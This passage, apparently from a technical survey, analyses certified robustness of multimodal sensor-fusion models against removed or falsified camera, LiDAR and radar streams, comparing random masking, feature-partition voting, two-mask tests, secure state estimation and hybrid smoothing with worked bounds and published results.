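RS-Del's independent deletions have a similar effect. If they leave five frames on average, about 0.6% of copies contain no video. At these settings, neither method produces copies without audio in practice. The pooled method needs 3,000 elements per copy, but only the 108 image frames would be left if all the audio were removed. Independent deletion would practically never remove all 79,380 audio samples.

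## Certifying whole-stream removal by random masking

Random masking extends smoothing to whole-stream removal by withholding whole sensors from copies of the input. Some copies then contain no LiDAR data, so an attacker who cuts the LiDAR doesn't change the votes on those copies.

Xue and colleagues developed such a method, multiplicative smoothing, in 2023. Their paper and a 2025 follow-up are about testing explanations of model predictions, so the features are image patches and pieces of text. But the 2023 proofs also allow a feature to be a group of values of any size, so a whole camera image or point cloud can count as one feature. Neither paper tests this, so the sensor figures below are calculations, not experimental results.

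### How multiplicative smoothing works

To make each random copy of the input, the procedure keeps each sensor with probability λ and replaces the others with their null inputs. The base model h gives every class a score between 0 and 1. The smoothed model averages these scores over the copies and predicts the class with the highest average. If h gives one class a score of 1 and the others 0 for each copy, the averages are vote shares.

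In symbols, the smoothed model is

g(x, α) = E[h(x ⊙ α ⊙ s)], where each sᵢ equals 1 with probability λ and 0 otherwise.

The mask α has a 0 for each sensor that the attacker has removed, and s is the defender's random mask.

Xue and colleagues prove that g is λ-Lipschitz in α, which means that removing r sensors changes the average score of any class by at most λr. The bound holds because removing sensors alters a copy only if s keeps at least one of them. Since s keeps each sensor with probability λ, it keeps at least one of the r removed sensors with probability at most λr. The score of an altered copy changes by at most 1, so the average changes by at most λr.

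In the worst case, removing r sensors lowers the winner's vote share by λr and raises the runner-up's by λr. The prediction therefore survives any r removals if the gap between their vote shares exceeds 2λr. Because the gap can't exceed 1, the certified radius can't exceed 1/(2λ). This limit is two sensors at λ = 0.25, and the method certifies nothing when λ is above 0.5.

The proof also requires the model to receive the same input whether a sensor is removed or masked. Xue and colleagues call this masking equivalence and show that the usual form of smoothing, which adds noise, can violate it. Noise added to a mask can change a 0 to another number, so the copy includes some of the data that should have been removed. In a car, the software must therefore use the same null input for a failed LiDAR as for one the procedure has masked.

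### Accuracy and stability in the experiments

Xue and colleagues tested the method on two image classifiers, Vision Transformer and ResNet50, and a language model, RoBERTa. They fine-tuned a separate version of each model on masked inputs for every keep probability λ. Accuracy fell as λ decreased, most sharply for ResNet50.

The certified limits were probably much smaller than the true ones. At λ = 1/8, a certificate can cover at most 4 of an image's 64 patches. In a search for successful attacks on 250 images, the predictions often held until the attack affected as much as half of the input. The search may have missed smaller successful attacks, but the difference is large.

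The 2023 paper describes the cost in accuracy as small. Jin and colleagues, whose 2025 follow-up shares two authors with it, call the trade-off severe. A draft of the follow-up gives these accuracies:

| Keep probability λ | Vision Transformer | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no masking) | 89.3% | 83.4% |
| 0.5 | 80.9% | 72.7% |
| 0.25 | 66.3% | 39.8% |

RoBERTa had only four emotions to choose from, so 39.8% is not far above guessing. However, Jin and colleagues did not fine-tune their standard models on masked inputs, which probably explains part of the disagreement. Wang and colleagues also found that models trained in the usual way predict poorly on randomly reduced inputs.

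Modality dropout is the form of training that matches random masking for a fused model. Without this training, masking would be of little use for a detector like the standard BEVFusion-MIT, which finds almost nothing when LiDAR is missing, because three quarters of the masked copies have no LiDAR data at λ = 0.25.

### The follow-up by sampling

Jin and colleagues' main method tests a random sample of feature combinations. It needs no smoothing, so it doesn't reduce accuracy. Each test adds at most r features to an explanation, and the stability rate is the share of all such additions that preserve the prediction. On their research blog, DebugML, they show a photograph with two similar-looking explanations whose stability rates are 37% and 76%.

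To estimate the rate to within ε with confidence 1 − δ, the method needs

N ≥ log(2/δ) / (2ε²)

random additions. Their experiments use ε = δ = 0.1, which gives 150 runs. Sampling has no limit like 1/(2λ), and for Vision Transformer it reached radii up to a hundred times larger than multiplicative smoothing did.

Multiplicative smoothing covers every combination within the radius, while a high stability rate can still leave out the few that an attacker would choose. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their certificates are statistical, not adversarial, and may not be enough when the stakes are high.

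They also found that mild smoothing, with λ of at least 0.5, often raises the stability rate while largely preserving accuracy. Their mathematical explanation is that masking weakens effects that depend on several features at once. If an effect requires k features together, its weight in the smoothed model is multiplied by λᵏ, because only that share of the masked copies keeps all k features.

This is a drawback for sensor fusion. A pedestrian may be ambiguous in the camera or LiDAR data alone but clear when the two are combined. At λ = 0.25, only 6% of copies include both sensors.

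### A sharper bound for independent masks

The 2λr condition assumes that every altered copy could switch from the winner to the runner-up. We can tighten it if the procedure decides independently for each sensor whether to keep it. As with deletion in MMCert, the attack then creates no new copies, so the result is the original vote among the copies without LiDAR.

With r removed sensors, the overlap is the probability that the random mask leaves out all of them anyway:

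ρ = (1 − λ)ʳ.

Let G_full be the winner's lead over some other class when all sensors work, and G_miss the same lead when the r sensors are missing. Let D be the average lead among copies of the full input that contain at least one of those sensors. Sorting the copies into these two groups gives

G_full = ρ · G_miss + (1 − ρ) · D.

Independence ensures that leaving out the removed sensors does not affect how often the others appear. D can't exceed 1, so G_miss is at least (G_full − (1 − ρ)) / ρ. The winner therefore keeps its lead whenever G_full exceeds 1 − ρ. This is MMCert's condition for deletion, with whole sensors as the elements.

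At λ = 0.25, the two bounds require the following gaps:

| Sensors removed | Overlap ρ | Gap for any masks (2λr) | Gap for independent masks (1 − ρ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.42 | 1.50 (impossible) | 0.58 |

To illustrate the sharper bound, suppose a car has a camera, a LiDAR and a radar, and λ = 0.5, so all eight combinations of sensors are equally likely. The base model predicts "clear road" from the radar alone, favors no class when all three sensors are missing, and predicts "pedestrian" in the other six cases. The vote is six to one for "pedestrian", so the gap is 5/8, or 0.625.

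The vote gap exceeds 0.5, the sharper bound's threshold for one removal, so the prediction is certified against the loss of any one sensor. If the attacker removes the LiDAR, four combinations remain, and "pedestrian" wins by two to one. The gap does not reach 0.75, the threshold for two removals, and removing both the camera and the LiDAR would change the prediction to "clear road". The 2λr condition requires a gap above 1, so it could not have certified even one removal.

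The sharper bound also removes the fixed limit on the radius, since 1 − ρ is always below 1. It works even when λ is above 0.5, where Jin and colleagues found that models keep most of their accuracy. For example, at λ = 0.6, a gap above 0.6 certifies the prediction against one removal.

### Independent or linked masks

With independent masks, computing the exact average takes 2ᵀ runs, one for each combination of the T sensors. Xue and colleagues had 64 patches, which would have made 2⁶⁴ runs, an impossible number, so they link the masks. Their construction amounts to placing each feature at a fixed point on a circle and moving a window around the circle. The window covers a fraction λ of the circumference, and each copy contains the features inside the window at one position. If the window has q positions, q runs give the exact average. They used q = 64 in most experiments, and 16 also worked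 well.

Every feature still has a keep probability of λ, so the 2λr condition applies. The sharper bound doesn't, as a car with two sensors shows. Let λ = 0.5, and place the camera and the LiDAR opposite each other on the circle, so that every masked copy contains exactly one of them. The base model gives "pedestrian" a score of 1 from the camera alone, and gives "pedestrian" 0.9 and "clear road" 0.1 from the LiDAR alone. Averaged over the copies, the gap is 0.9, well above the 0.5 that would be enough with independent masks.

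If the attacker cuts the camera, half of the copies become empty. The original vote included no empty copies, so the base model might label them all "clear road", which would then win by 0.55 to 0.45.

A car with 12 sensors has only 4,096 possible combinations of masked and unmasked sensors, so its engineers can mask each sensor independently and still compute the exact average over all masks. With more sensors, they can sample masks at random and estimate the average with a confidence interval, as in ordinary randomized smoothing.

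### Why few sensors are a bad case

Random masking works poorly on a car with one camera and one LiDAR. At λ = 0.25, the copies have the following contents:

| Contents | Share of copies |
|---|---|
| No sensor | 56.25% |
| Camera only | 18.75% |
| LiDAR only | 18.75% |
| Both sensors | 6.25% |

The base model receives the same empty input in 56% of cases, whatever the scene. If it casts a full vote for "clear road" on that input, the smoothed model predicts "clear road" for every scene, which makes it perfectly robust but useless.

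The base model can avoid this by giving all classes equal scores when it receives no data. The gap is then at most 0.44, while a certificate for one removal requires more than 0.25. The winning class therefore needs an average lead of more than 57% on the copies that contain any data. With 12 equally informative sensors, only 3% of copies would be empty, and a lead of about 26% on the rest would be enough.

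Changing λ does not solve the problem, because for two sensors and one removal, the required lead on non-empty copies is 1 / (2 − λ). It rises to 67% at λ = 0.5 and stays above 50% however small λ becomes.

Adding sensors helps only if they observe the same object. The nuScenes car has 12 sensors, but a pedestrian ahead may be visible only to the front camera, the LiDAR and one radar, so for detecting that pedestrian the car is closer to a three-sensor system. At λ = 0.25, 42% of the masked copies contain none of these three sensors.

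The certifier can also use different keep probabilities for different sensors, replacing (1 − λ)ʳ with the product of the removed sensors' probabilities of being absent. If the attacker cannot reach the camera, every copy can include it, which eliminates empty copies. But this adds little when the only sensors are a camera and a LiDAR. Suppose each copy counts as one full vote for the class the base model predicts. If λ for the LiDAR is below 0.5, the camera-only copies always have a majority, so the LiDAR can never change the result. If λ is above 0.5, the certificate holds exactly when the model makes the same prediction with and without LiDAR, which two ordinary runs of the base model would also show.

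### Random masking or testing every combination

For a system with few sensors and known null inputs, testing every combination of missing sensors is the better method. Certifying the nuScenes car against the loss of any two sensors takes 79 runs, while computing the exact smoothed prediction takes 4,096 runs, or almost three minutes at the speed of the Grace-BEV detector.

Those 4,096 runs would also make the bound unnecessary, because the certifier could weight the base model's scores for every combination appropriately and get the exact smoothed prediction after any removal. The bound 1 − ρ is useful only when there are too many combinations to run.

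In a network of 100 sensors, testing every combination of up to three removals takes 166,751 runs. Random masking at λ = 0.25 requires a gap above 0.58. For a model with eight classes, 100 unanimous votes are more than enough, since they prove a gap of 0.83. The number of votes needed depends on how clear the result is, not on the number of sensors. Each copy would contain 25 sensors on average, so the method suits networks in which many sensors provide overlapping information.

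A certificate from random masking applies only to the smoothed model, so the car has to use that model for its predictions, which means running the original model on many masked copies of each input. If engineers have already trained a fused model with modality dropout, they can test it directly and keep using it with a single run per prediction.

### When the system sees only the damaged input

So far, the certifier has started from complete data and checked whether removing a stream would change the prediction. When a car has already lost its LiDAR, the reverse question is whether its prediction would have been different with the LiDAR working.

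Testing combinations can't show whether the missing scan would have changed the result, because the car doesn't have that scan. The sampling method of Jin and colleagues has the same limitation, since it adds features from an input it already has in full. Multiplicative smoothing can show this because it limits a sensor's influence on the result, whatever data that sensor would have delivered.

The same equation as before applies, but now the car knows G_miss and wants to know whether G_full is positive. In the worst case, every copy that contains a missing sensor would have gone to another class, which makes D equal to −1. Then

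G_full ≥ ρ · G_miss − (1 − ρ).

The prediction is certain to match the one from complete data if the gap on the damaged input exceeds (1 − ρ) / ρ. The required gap depends on the keep probability:

| Missing sensors | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.25 | λ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.23 | 0.78 | impossible |
| 3 | 0.37 | impossible | impossible |

The requirement is stricter than for complete data because restoring a sensor creates copies that the base model has never classified. A certificate is possible only if ρ is above one half, so for three missing sensors λ must be below about 0.21.

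With only two sensors, such as a camera and a LiDAR, no keep probability can certify the removal of one if the base model gives all classes equal scores on empty copies. If the LiDAR is missing, a share λ(1 − λ) of copies of the complete data would contain only the camera, while a larger share, λ, would contain the LiDAR. The copies with the LiDAR could therefore always overturn the prediction made from the camera alone. With three sensors and λ = 0.25, a certificate for one missing sensor is possible, but it requires a gap of 0.33, and the two remaining sensors can produce at most 0.44, so their predictions must agree strongly.

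Xue and colleagues call the corresponding property incremental stability. A prediction made from part of the input has this property if it does not change when up to r more features become visible. They measured smaller radii for it than for decremental stability, which starts from the full input, because a base model is usually less confident when fewer features are visible. A damaged input therefore tends to produce a smaller gap, even though the certificate requires a larger one in that case.

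Their blog, DebugML, reports results for a Vision Transformer with a quarter of each image visible and λ = 1/8. For about 20% of images, the model assigned the visible part the same class as the full image, with an incremental radius of at least 1% of the image. A single patch is 1.6% of the image, so a radius of 1% may not cover even one added patch. The car example corresponds to restoring all 48 hidden patches, but with λ = 1/8 the radius cannot exceed four patches.

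The car does not need to detect which sensor has failed, as long as the failed sensor delivers the same null input as a masked one. At λ = 0.25, a gap above 0.33 guarantees that no single missing sensor could have changed the prediction. If the gap is smaller, the car can treat the result as uncertain and slow down.

A prediction can be wrong even when its gap is large enough to certify it. Suppose the LiDAR fails at night, and the camera and radar both miss a pedestrian. The smoothed model predicts "clear road" with a gap of 0.4. The certificate then proves that the model would have made the same prediction even if the LiDAR had worked and recorded the pedestrian perfectly. The failure doesn't change the prediction because the smoothed model gives the LiDAR too little influence to correct the other two sensors.

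## When the attacker falsifies data as well as removing it

A false sensor stream can do more damage than a missing one. In the tests described earlier, blank cameras lowered the score of the fusion detector BEVFusion-MIT by about a sixth. In *Fusion is Not Enough*, Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023) left the LiDAR data intact and placed an adversarial patch, a printable pattern designed to cause errors, on roads or walls in the camera images. In the two fusion models that were sensitive to changes anywhere in the image, mAP fell by more than half, from 0.824 to 0.353. The comparison is rough because the models and scenes differ.

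A blank camera image contains no evidence, but an attacker who can falsify the image can search for the one that shifts the network's features in the most harmful direction. This shift then spreads from the camera features to the fused features.

Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Parvez (2026) point out in *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* that a model may handle a missing modality well and still fail when that modality contradicts the others. They asked ten models about objects, such as a barking dog, that a person can recognise equally well from video, audio or text. They then replaced some of the streams with content about a different object. False text lowered accuracy by an average of 19.5 points, false video by 6.1, and false audio hardly at all.

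When all three streams were false, human annotators judged that the model should decline to answer in about 98% of cases. Two of the models declined less than 20% of the time when they did not use step-by-step reasoning. The tested models, such as Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4o-mini, are no longer current. The test was also mild in one respect, because Al Nazi and colleagues chose each false stream independently and two of them rarely agreed, whereas a real attacker would make them consistent.

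### Voting among models that see separate sensors

One way to limit the damage is to give each sensor only one vote. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2023), in *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks*, do this for individual input features with a method called feature partition aggregation (FPA). They divide the features into T non-overlapping groups and train a small submodel on each. Every submodel casts one vote, and the class with the most votes becomes the prediction. A changed feature can affect only one submodel, so it can change only one vote.

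As in PointCert, the point-cloud method with fixed groups, a changed vote reduces the winner's lead by at most two. The certified number of changed features is therefore

r = ⌊(votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up) / 2⌋,

where one is first subtracted from the lead if the runner-up would win a tie. Like PointCert's, this certificate has no error level.

FPA's guarantee also covers the training data. Hammoudeh and Lowd give the example of a sensor network in which an attacker controls one sensor and can falsify its readings in every training example and during use. The false readings still reach only one of FPA's submodels. Randomized ablation offers no protection against false training data.

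They compared FPA with an improved version of randomized ablation on two image collections and two tables of data. The image tasks are CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, and the handwritten digits of MNIST. The other two tasks are to predict a temperature to within 3°C (Weather) and a house price to within 15% (Ames). The radius counts changed pixels or table columns:

| Dataset | Median radius, FPA | Median radius, ablation | Clean accuracy, FPA | Clean accuracy, ablation | Clean accuracy, FPA set to ablation's radius |
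|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 13 | 10 | 62.4% | 64.7% | 75.0% |
| MNIST | 12 | 10 | 87.2% | 93.1% | 96.1% |
| Weather | 4 | 1 | 76.1% | 75.2% | 85.3% |
| Ames | 3 | 1 | 65.5% | 67.2% | 84.6% |

At the same radius, FPA was more accurate than randomized ablation on all four datasets. It was also much faster, taking 7.3 milliseconds to certify a CIFAR-10 image with 115 submodels. Randomized ablation took 5.4 seconds and classified up to 100,000 reduced copies of the image.

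FPA's image results depend on a second voting round, in which all submodels choose between the two leading classes. With a single round, FPA's median radius was 11 on CIFAR-10 and 9 on MNIST, which is below ablation's 10. On the tabular data, FPA used decision trees while ablation had to use simpler linear models, but FPA stayed ahead when it used linear models too.

To apply FPA to a car, we can give each sensor its own submodel. If a sensor fails, its submodel abstains. Removing a sensor then deletes at most one vote for the winner, so the lead shrinks by one. Falsifying the sensor can move that vote to the runner-up, so the lead shrinks by two. Leaving ties aside, a winner with a lead of L votes is certain to survive

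- r removals if L > r,
- r replacements if L > 2r,
- a removals together with b replacements if L > a + 2b.

Suppose five of seven sensors vote for "pedestrian" and two for "clear road". If the attacker removes two of the five, "pedestrian" still wins three to two. If the attacker instead falsifies one of the five so that it votes for "clear road", "pedestrian" wins four to three, but if the attacker falsifies two, "clear road" wins four to three.

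By the same arithmetic, the published median radius of 4 changed features on Weather requires a median lead of at least 8 votes, which would be enough to withstand the removal of 8 features.

If the camera's submodel treats a black image as an empty road instead of abstaining, cutting the camera changes the submodel's vote just as a false image would. Developers can easily prevent this for a known null input by programming the submodel to abstain whenever it receives one. But a frozen frame looks like real data, so the certifier has to count it as a replacement.

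Hammoudeh and Lowd note two drawbacks of voting. Separating two features loses the information in their combination, and every wrong vote cancels a right one. They therefore recommend dividing the information evenly between submodels. This is easy for images because neighbouring pixels are similar. On CIFAR-10, giving each submodel regularly spaced pixels raised certified accuracy by up to 15.6 points over a random division. In a car, the information is already divided unevenly between the sensors, and a radar that can't tell a pedestrian from a signpost has the same vote as the LiDAR.

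### The two-mask test

A second approach keeps the fused model whole and uses it to identify which sensor's data has been falsified. It comes from *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021), a defence against adversarial patches. The attacker may place one patch anywhere in an image, and the defender doesn't know where. The defender applies masks to the image one at a time, choosing them so that at least one hides the whole patch. It is difficult to tell which masked image gives a prediction unaffected by the patch.

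To adapt the method to sensors, we can let each mask replace one sensor's data with its null input. The procedure is then:

1. Withhold each sensor in turn and record the predictions. If they all agree, return that class.
2. Otherwise, take each prediction that differs from the majority. Keep its sensor withheld and also withhold every other sensor in turn.
3. If all these second-round predictions agree with the first-round one, return that class.
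4. If no dissenting prediction passes this check, return the majority class.

Suppose a car has a camera, a thermal camera, a LiDAR and a radar, and the attacker makes the LiDAR report an empty road when a pedestrian is ahead. The model predicts "clear road" when any of the other three sensors is withheld, because the false LiDAR data remains, and "pedestrian" only when the LiDAR is withheld. Three of the four predictions are therefore wrong. In the second round, the model predicts "pedestrian" from every pair of unaltered sensors, so the procedure returns "pedestrian" despite the first-round majority.

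Xiang and colleagues prove that the procedure always returns the correct class if the model classifies the undamaged input correctly under every pair of masks, including two identical ones. For sensors, this means correct predictions with any one or any two of them missing. The proof covers the three ways in which the procedure can end:

- **Agreement in the first round.** One of the first-round inputs lacks the false sensor. It contains only true data, so its prediction is correct, and if all predictions agree, they are all correct.
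- **A dissenting prediction passes the second round.** One of the second-round inputs also lacks the false sensor, so its prediction is correct. A wrong class therefore can't win unanimous support.
- **The majority wins by default.** If the majority were wrong, the correct prediction made without the false sensor would have been a dissenting one. All its second-round predictions would have been correct, and the procedure would have returned it earlier.

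The certifier can use the removal test for falsified data too. For the nuScenes car, if the model is correct in all 79 runs of the test for the removal of any two sensors, the scene is also certified against one false sensor, provided that the car uses the two-mask procedure to make its predictions.

The same proof works for q false sensors if each mask withholds q sensors and the model predicts correctly with up to 2q sensors missing. For q = 2, checking this condition on the nuScenes car takes 781 model runs.

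On ImageNet photographs, the original method reached 83.9% clean accuracy and certified 62.1% of the images against a square patch covering 2% of the pixels. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends it to classifiers that assign several labels to one image, a task closer to labelling a street scene with both cars and pedestrians. Masking a small square usually leaves the object recognisable, so these rates are weak evidence of how well the method would work when masking sensors. If only the front camera, the LiDAR and one radar can observe a pedestrian, the test requires the model to recognise the pedestrian from each of the three alone.

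With only two sensors, the two-mask test leaves no data to classify, and no other method can do better. Suppose the camera shows a pedestrian and the LiDAR shows an empty road. The pedestrian may be real and the LiDAR scan false, or the road may be empty and the camera image false. The model receives the same input in both cases, so any class it chooses is wrong in at least one of them.

This argument extends to larger systems. If two scenes of different classes give the same readings on all but two sensors, the attacker can make the inputs identical by falsifying one of these sensors in the first scene and the other in the second. Protection against one false sensor in every scene is therefore possible only if the data still determine the class when any two sensors are missing. If the certifier knows which sensor is exposed, the model can ignore it, so the data need to determine the class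 with only one sensor missing.

### Erasures, errors and secure state estimation

Coding theory, the study of how to send messages over unreliable channels, has the same factor of two. An erasure is a missing symbol whose position is known, and an error is a changed symbol whose position is unknown. If any two valid messages differ in at least d places, the receiver can always correct a erasures and b errors when a + 2b < d. This is the voting condition, with d in place of the lead L.

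The simplest code repeats a bit several times. If the sender transmits 1 as 111, the receiver can recover it from a single surviving copy, but two errors turn it into 001 and the majority is wrong. Sensors that all vote for the same class behave like such a code:

| Sensors in agreement | Removals survived | Replacements survived |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 7 | 6 | 3 |
| 12 | 11 | 5 |

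Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, carried this idea over to control engineering. They study a system whose state x changes by a fixed linear rule, such as the temperatures in a chemical plant, and p sensors that each measure some combination of the state's components:

x(t + 1) = A x(t), y(t) = C x(t) + e(t).

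Here y contains the sensor readings and e contains whatever the attacker adds to them. The attacker may add numbers of any size, but only to the same q sensors throughout. An observer can always recover the state after T steps if and only if every non-zero state z satisfies

|supp(Cz) ∪ supp(CAz) ∪ … ∪ supp(CAᵀ⁻¹z)| > 2q,

where supp lists the sensors with a non-zero reading. Put differently, any two different states must lead to different readings on more than 2q sensors at some point during those steps.

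Three thermometers in the same room meet the condition for q = 1, since two different temperatures would give different readings on all three. Two thermometers do not meet it, because if one reads 20°C and the other 30°C, nobody can tell which is false.

The number of false sensors must therefore always be less than half of the total. Fawzi and colleagues also prove that almost all linear systems reach this limit, which is five for a system with 12 sensors. The situation in a car is less encouraging, because a pedestrian in front of the car never influences the rear camera, whereas in a typical linear system every part of the state eventually influences every sensor.

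Detecting a false sensor is easier than correcting for it. *Linear system security* (2017) describes a system with seven sensors that can detect up to four false ones but correct for at most two. Such a system can also tolerate the loss of any four sensors, so its limits for detecting false data and surviving removal are the same. A car with one camera and one LiDAR can't correct a false stream, but it can detect that the two disagree and slow down.

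### Odd-one-out fusion

Other researchers have trained networks to find the false stream without proving robustness. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries*, added two components to a model that fuses three modalities. The first, an odd-one-out network, compares the features of the modalities and estimates the probability that each one is false, or that none is. The second is a set of four fusion modules, one that uses all three modalities and three that each leave out a different one. The model averages the four outputs, weighted by the estimated probabilities, to produce the final features.

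They trained these components on attacked inputs and left the encoders unchanged. One test used kitchen videos in which the model had to name the action from video frames, motion and sound. The attacks were small, changing each value in a video frame by at most 8 out of 256. The figures are the percentages of actions named correctly:

| Model | No attack | Video attacked | Motion attacked | Sound attacked |
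|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fusion | 30.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Model trained without the attacked modality | – | 21.9 | 23.8 | 25.6 |
| Odd-one-out fusion | 31.4 | 16.8 | 22.1 | 22.1 |

The second row shows the accuracy possible with one stream missing. Removing the video lowers accuracy by about eight points, while a barely visible change to the video lowers it by the full 30. Odd-one-out fusion recovered most of the difference between these two drops.

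Odd-one-out fusion worked even better at detecting cars in KITTI street scenes. An attack on one modality reduced the average precision of standard fusion from 93.5 to between 1.6 and 14.3, while odd-one-out fusion kept between 85.1 and 89.8. Yang and colleagues attribute the better result to the greater overlap between the three KITTI modalities. On KITTI, the odd-one-out network identified the attacked modality in at least 93% of cases. On the kitchen videos, it wrongly reported an attack in a third of the undamaged clips.

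Averaging the outputs of three separate models also gave 0.0% accuracy under each attack in the kitchen test. A false stream can make one model's score for a class extreme enough to outweigh the other two models, which can't happen when each model has exactly one vote.

These results from 2021 do not guarantee robustness. The attacker knew the defence but used one standard method with ten optimisation steps, and a stronger attack might succeed. In both tests, two of the three modalities also depend on camera images. The motion data come from the video frames, and one of the two depth maps in KITTI comes from a pair of cameras. An attacker who controls what the cameras record could falsify both modalities, making the unaltered one the one that disagrees with the others.

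Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) also take an empirical approach in *Vulnerability-Aware Robust Multimodal Adversarial Training*. They measure how vulnerable each modality is during training and account for it when training on attacked inputs. They report robustness gains of 12.73%, 22.21% and 11.19% on three datasets.

### Removing one stream and disturbing another

An attacker might also cut the LiDAR and slightly alter the camera image at the same time. Separate certificates for each part of the attack do not guarantee robustness to both together. Suppose a model predicts "pedestrian" whenever at least one of the two sensors detects a person, and both initially do. Cutting the LiDAR alone does not change the prediction, nor does any alteration of the image alone, but an attacker who does both can change it.

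Delattre and colleagues prove the corresponding result for randomized smoothing. Their attacker changes both a text, made of discrete tokens (words or parts of words), and an image, which changes by continuous amounts. The smoothed model adds random changes to the text and Gaussian noise to the image. As in the Neyman-Pearson argument described earlier, the worst possible model votes for the winner on the copies that the attack makes rarest.

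We rank the copies by their likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely a copy becomes after the attack. In the counterexample, the text has two possible versions, with ratios of 1 and a large number M. For an image shift of size r and noise of standard deviation 1, the logarithm of the joint ratio is log γ₁ + r z₂ − r²/2, where γ₁ is the ratio for the text and z₂ is the position of the noisy image along the direction of the shift. The worst model selects all copies for which this sum is below some limit, so a high ratio for the text can offset a low ratio for the image. Two separate certificates use one fixed limit for the text and another for the image, and no choice of these limits selects the same copies.

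Their theorem calculates the joint worst case directly. Let p_A be the share of copies that the model labels "unsafe", σ the standard deviation of the image noise and Φ the cumulative normal distribution. For a given change to the text and an image change of size r, the calculation has two steps. The first finds the cut-off t at which the selected copies have a total probability of p_A before the attack:

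Σ p₁(z) Φ(u(z)) = p_A, with u(z) = (r²/2 + σ²(log t − log γ₁(z))) / (σr).

The sum runs over all random versions z of the text, and p₁(z) is their probability. The second step calculates the probability of the same copies after the attack, using the new text probabilities p₁′(z):

V = Σ p₁′(z) Φ(u(z) − r/σ).

V is the smallest share of "unsafe" votes that the attack can leave. It never rises as r grows, so the certifier only has to test the largest permitted image change. It repeats the calculation for every permitted change to the text and certifies the prediction if the lowest V is above the decision threshold.

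### What hybrid smoothing certifies

Delattre and colleagues tested their method on LLaVA-Guard, a model that labels combinations of text and images as safe or unsafe. They selected 400 hateful memes whose text and image are each harmless alone but unsafe together. The attacker could alter the image and append tokens to the text. The averages below come from the 100 examples for which at least one method gave a useful certificate:

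| Method | Image radius | Appended tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothing the image only | 3.99 | 0 |
| Smoothing the text only | 0 | 3.26 |
| Hybrid smoothing | 3.76 | 3.07 |

The image radius is the total size of the change to the image, calculated as the square root of the summed squared changes. For hybrid smoothing, this radius applies when the attacker also appends one token. The joint guarantee is about 6% weaker than each separate guarantee. Delattre and colleagues point out that the separate certificates give no protection against a joint attack.

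The radii look large partly because the threshold is unusually low. The smoothed model predicts "unsafe" if more than 0.0046% of the copies, or about one in 22,000, receive that label. The formula for image-only smoothing is r = σ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(τ)), where τ is the threshold. With noise of σ = 1, this threshold adds 3.91 to the radius that a majority vote would give. A low threshold suits a filter that should rarely miss harmful content, but the resulting radii are not comparable with those from a majority vote between "pedestrian" and "clear road".

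The results were also weaker when the attacker could change tokens anywhere in the text, because changing one or two words is often enough to make an unsafe prompt safe. The average text budget was then 1.02 tokens with text-only smoothing and 0.33 with hybrid smoothing.

The text budget counts tokens that the attacker appends or changes. It does not cover removing a sensor. A certificate for whole-stream removal would be impossible in the main test, because the researchers chose only memes that the classifier labels as safe when either the text or the image is missing.

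The mathematics can still be applied to a removed sensor. Suppose the smoothed model adds Gaussian noise to every camera image and keeps the LiDAR with probability λ. Copies without LiDAR make up a share 1 − λ of the total. Even if all copies with LiDAR voted for the winner, the winner's share among the remaining copies must be at least (p_A − λ) / (1 − λ). After the attacker cuts the LiDAR, only this kind of copy is left, and noise smoothing limits how much an altered camera image can reduce the share. The result, which also follows from the theorem, is

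V = Φ( Φ⁻¹((p_A − λ) / (1 − λ)) − r/σ ).

With λ = 0.25, σ = 0.5 and a winning share of 95%, the majority holds even if the attacker removes the LiDAR and changes the camera data by any amount up to 0.75. If the attacker can't touch the LiDAR, this radius is 0.82. With a winning share of 70%, the radius is 0.13 if the attacker can remove the LiDAR and 0.26 if not, so allowing for its removal halves the guaranteed radius.

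When the null input is known, testing both cases separately is simpler and usually gives a larger radius. The certifier adds noise to the camera image and takes one vote with the LiDAR data and another with an empty cloud. If the same class wins with 99% in the first vote and 80% in the second, the radii for σ = 0.5 are 1.16 and 0.42, and the smaller radius holds for the combined attack. Two votes are enough because there are only two possible LiDAR inputs, and each vote covers every small change to the camera image. The certifier must still divide the permitted error level between the two votes.

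### Certificates for rotated and shifted vehicles

COMMIT, the certification method by Huang and colleagues, deals with changes that affect the camera and the LiDAR at once. The vehicle ahead turns by up to 30° in either direction, or its distance varies between 10 and 15 m. Both sensors record the change correctly, so their data agree, and neither voting nor an odd-one-out network would detect an inconsistency.

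The method divides the range of angles into 600 steps of 0.1°. At each step, it runs the detector on 1,000 copies of the scene with Gaussian noise added to both the image and the point cloud, and uses the median of the outputs. The noise only has to cover the small differences between one step and the next. The lowest result over all steps gives the guarantee. The proof assumes that the distortion within each step is greatest at the ends. Huang and colleagues checked this assumption in experiments but did not prove it.

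They tested five detectors in 62 simulated scenes for each type of change. All five detected the vehicle correctly in every unaltered scene. The table gives the percentage of scenes certified over the full range, first for a detection with a confidence of at least 0.8 and then for a box with an IoU of at least 0.5:

| Detector | Sensors | Rotation, detection | Rotation, box | Shift, detection | Shift, box |
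|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonoCon | Camera | 75.8 | 0 | 27.4 | 0 |
| SECOND | LiDAR | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| CLOCs | Both | 50.0 | 53.2 | 61.3 | 48.4 |
| FocalsConv | Both | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MVX-Net | Both | 99.7 | 0 | 85.5 | 0 |

The certified share of 99.7% for MVX-Net can't be correct, because it can't exceed the share of scenes that the smoothed detector passed under an actual attack, which was only 93.5%.

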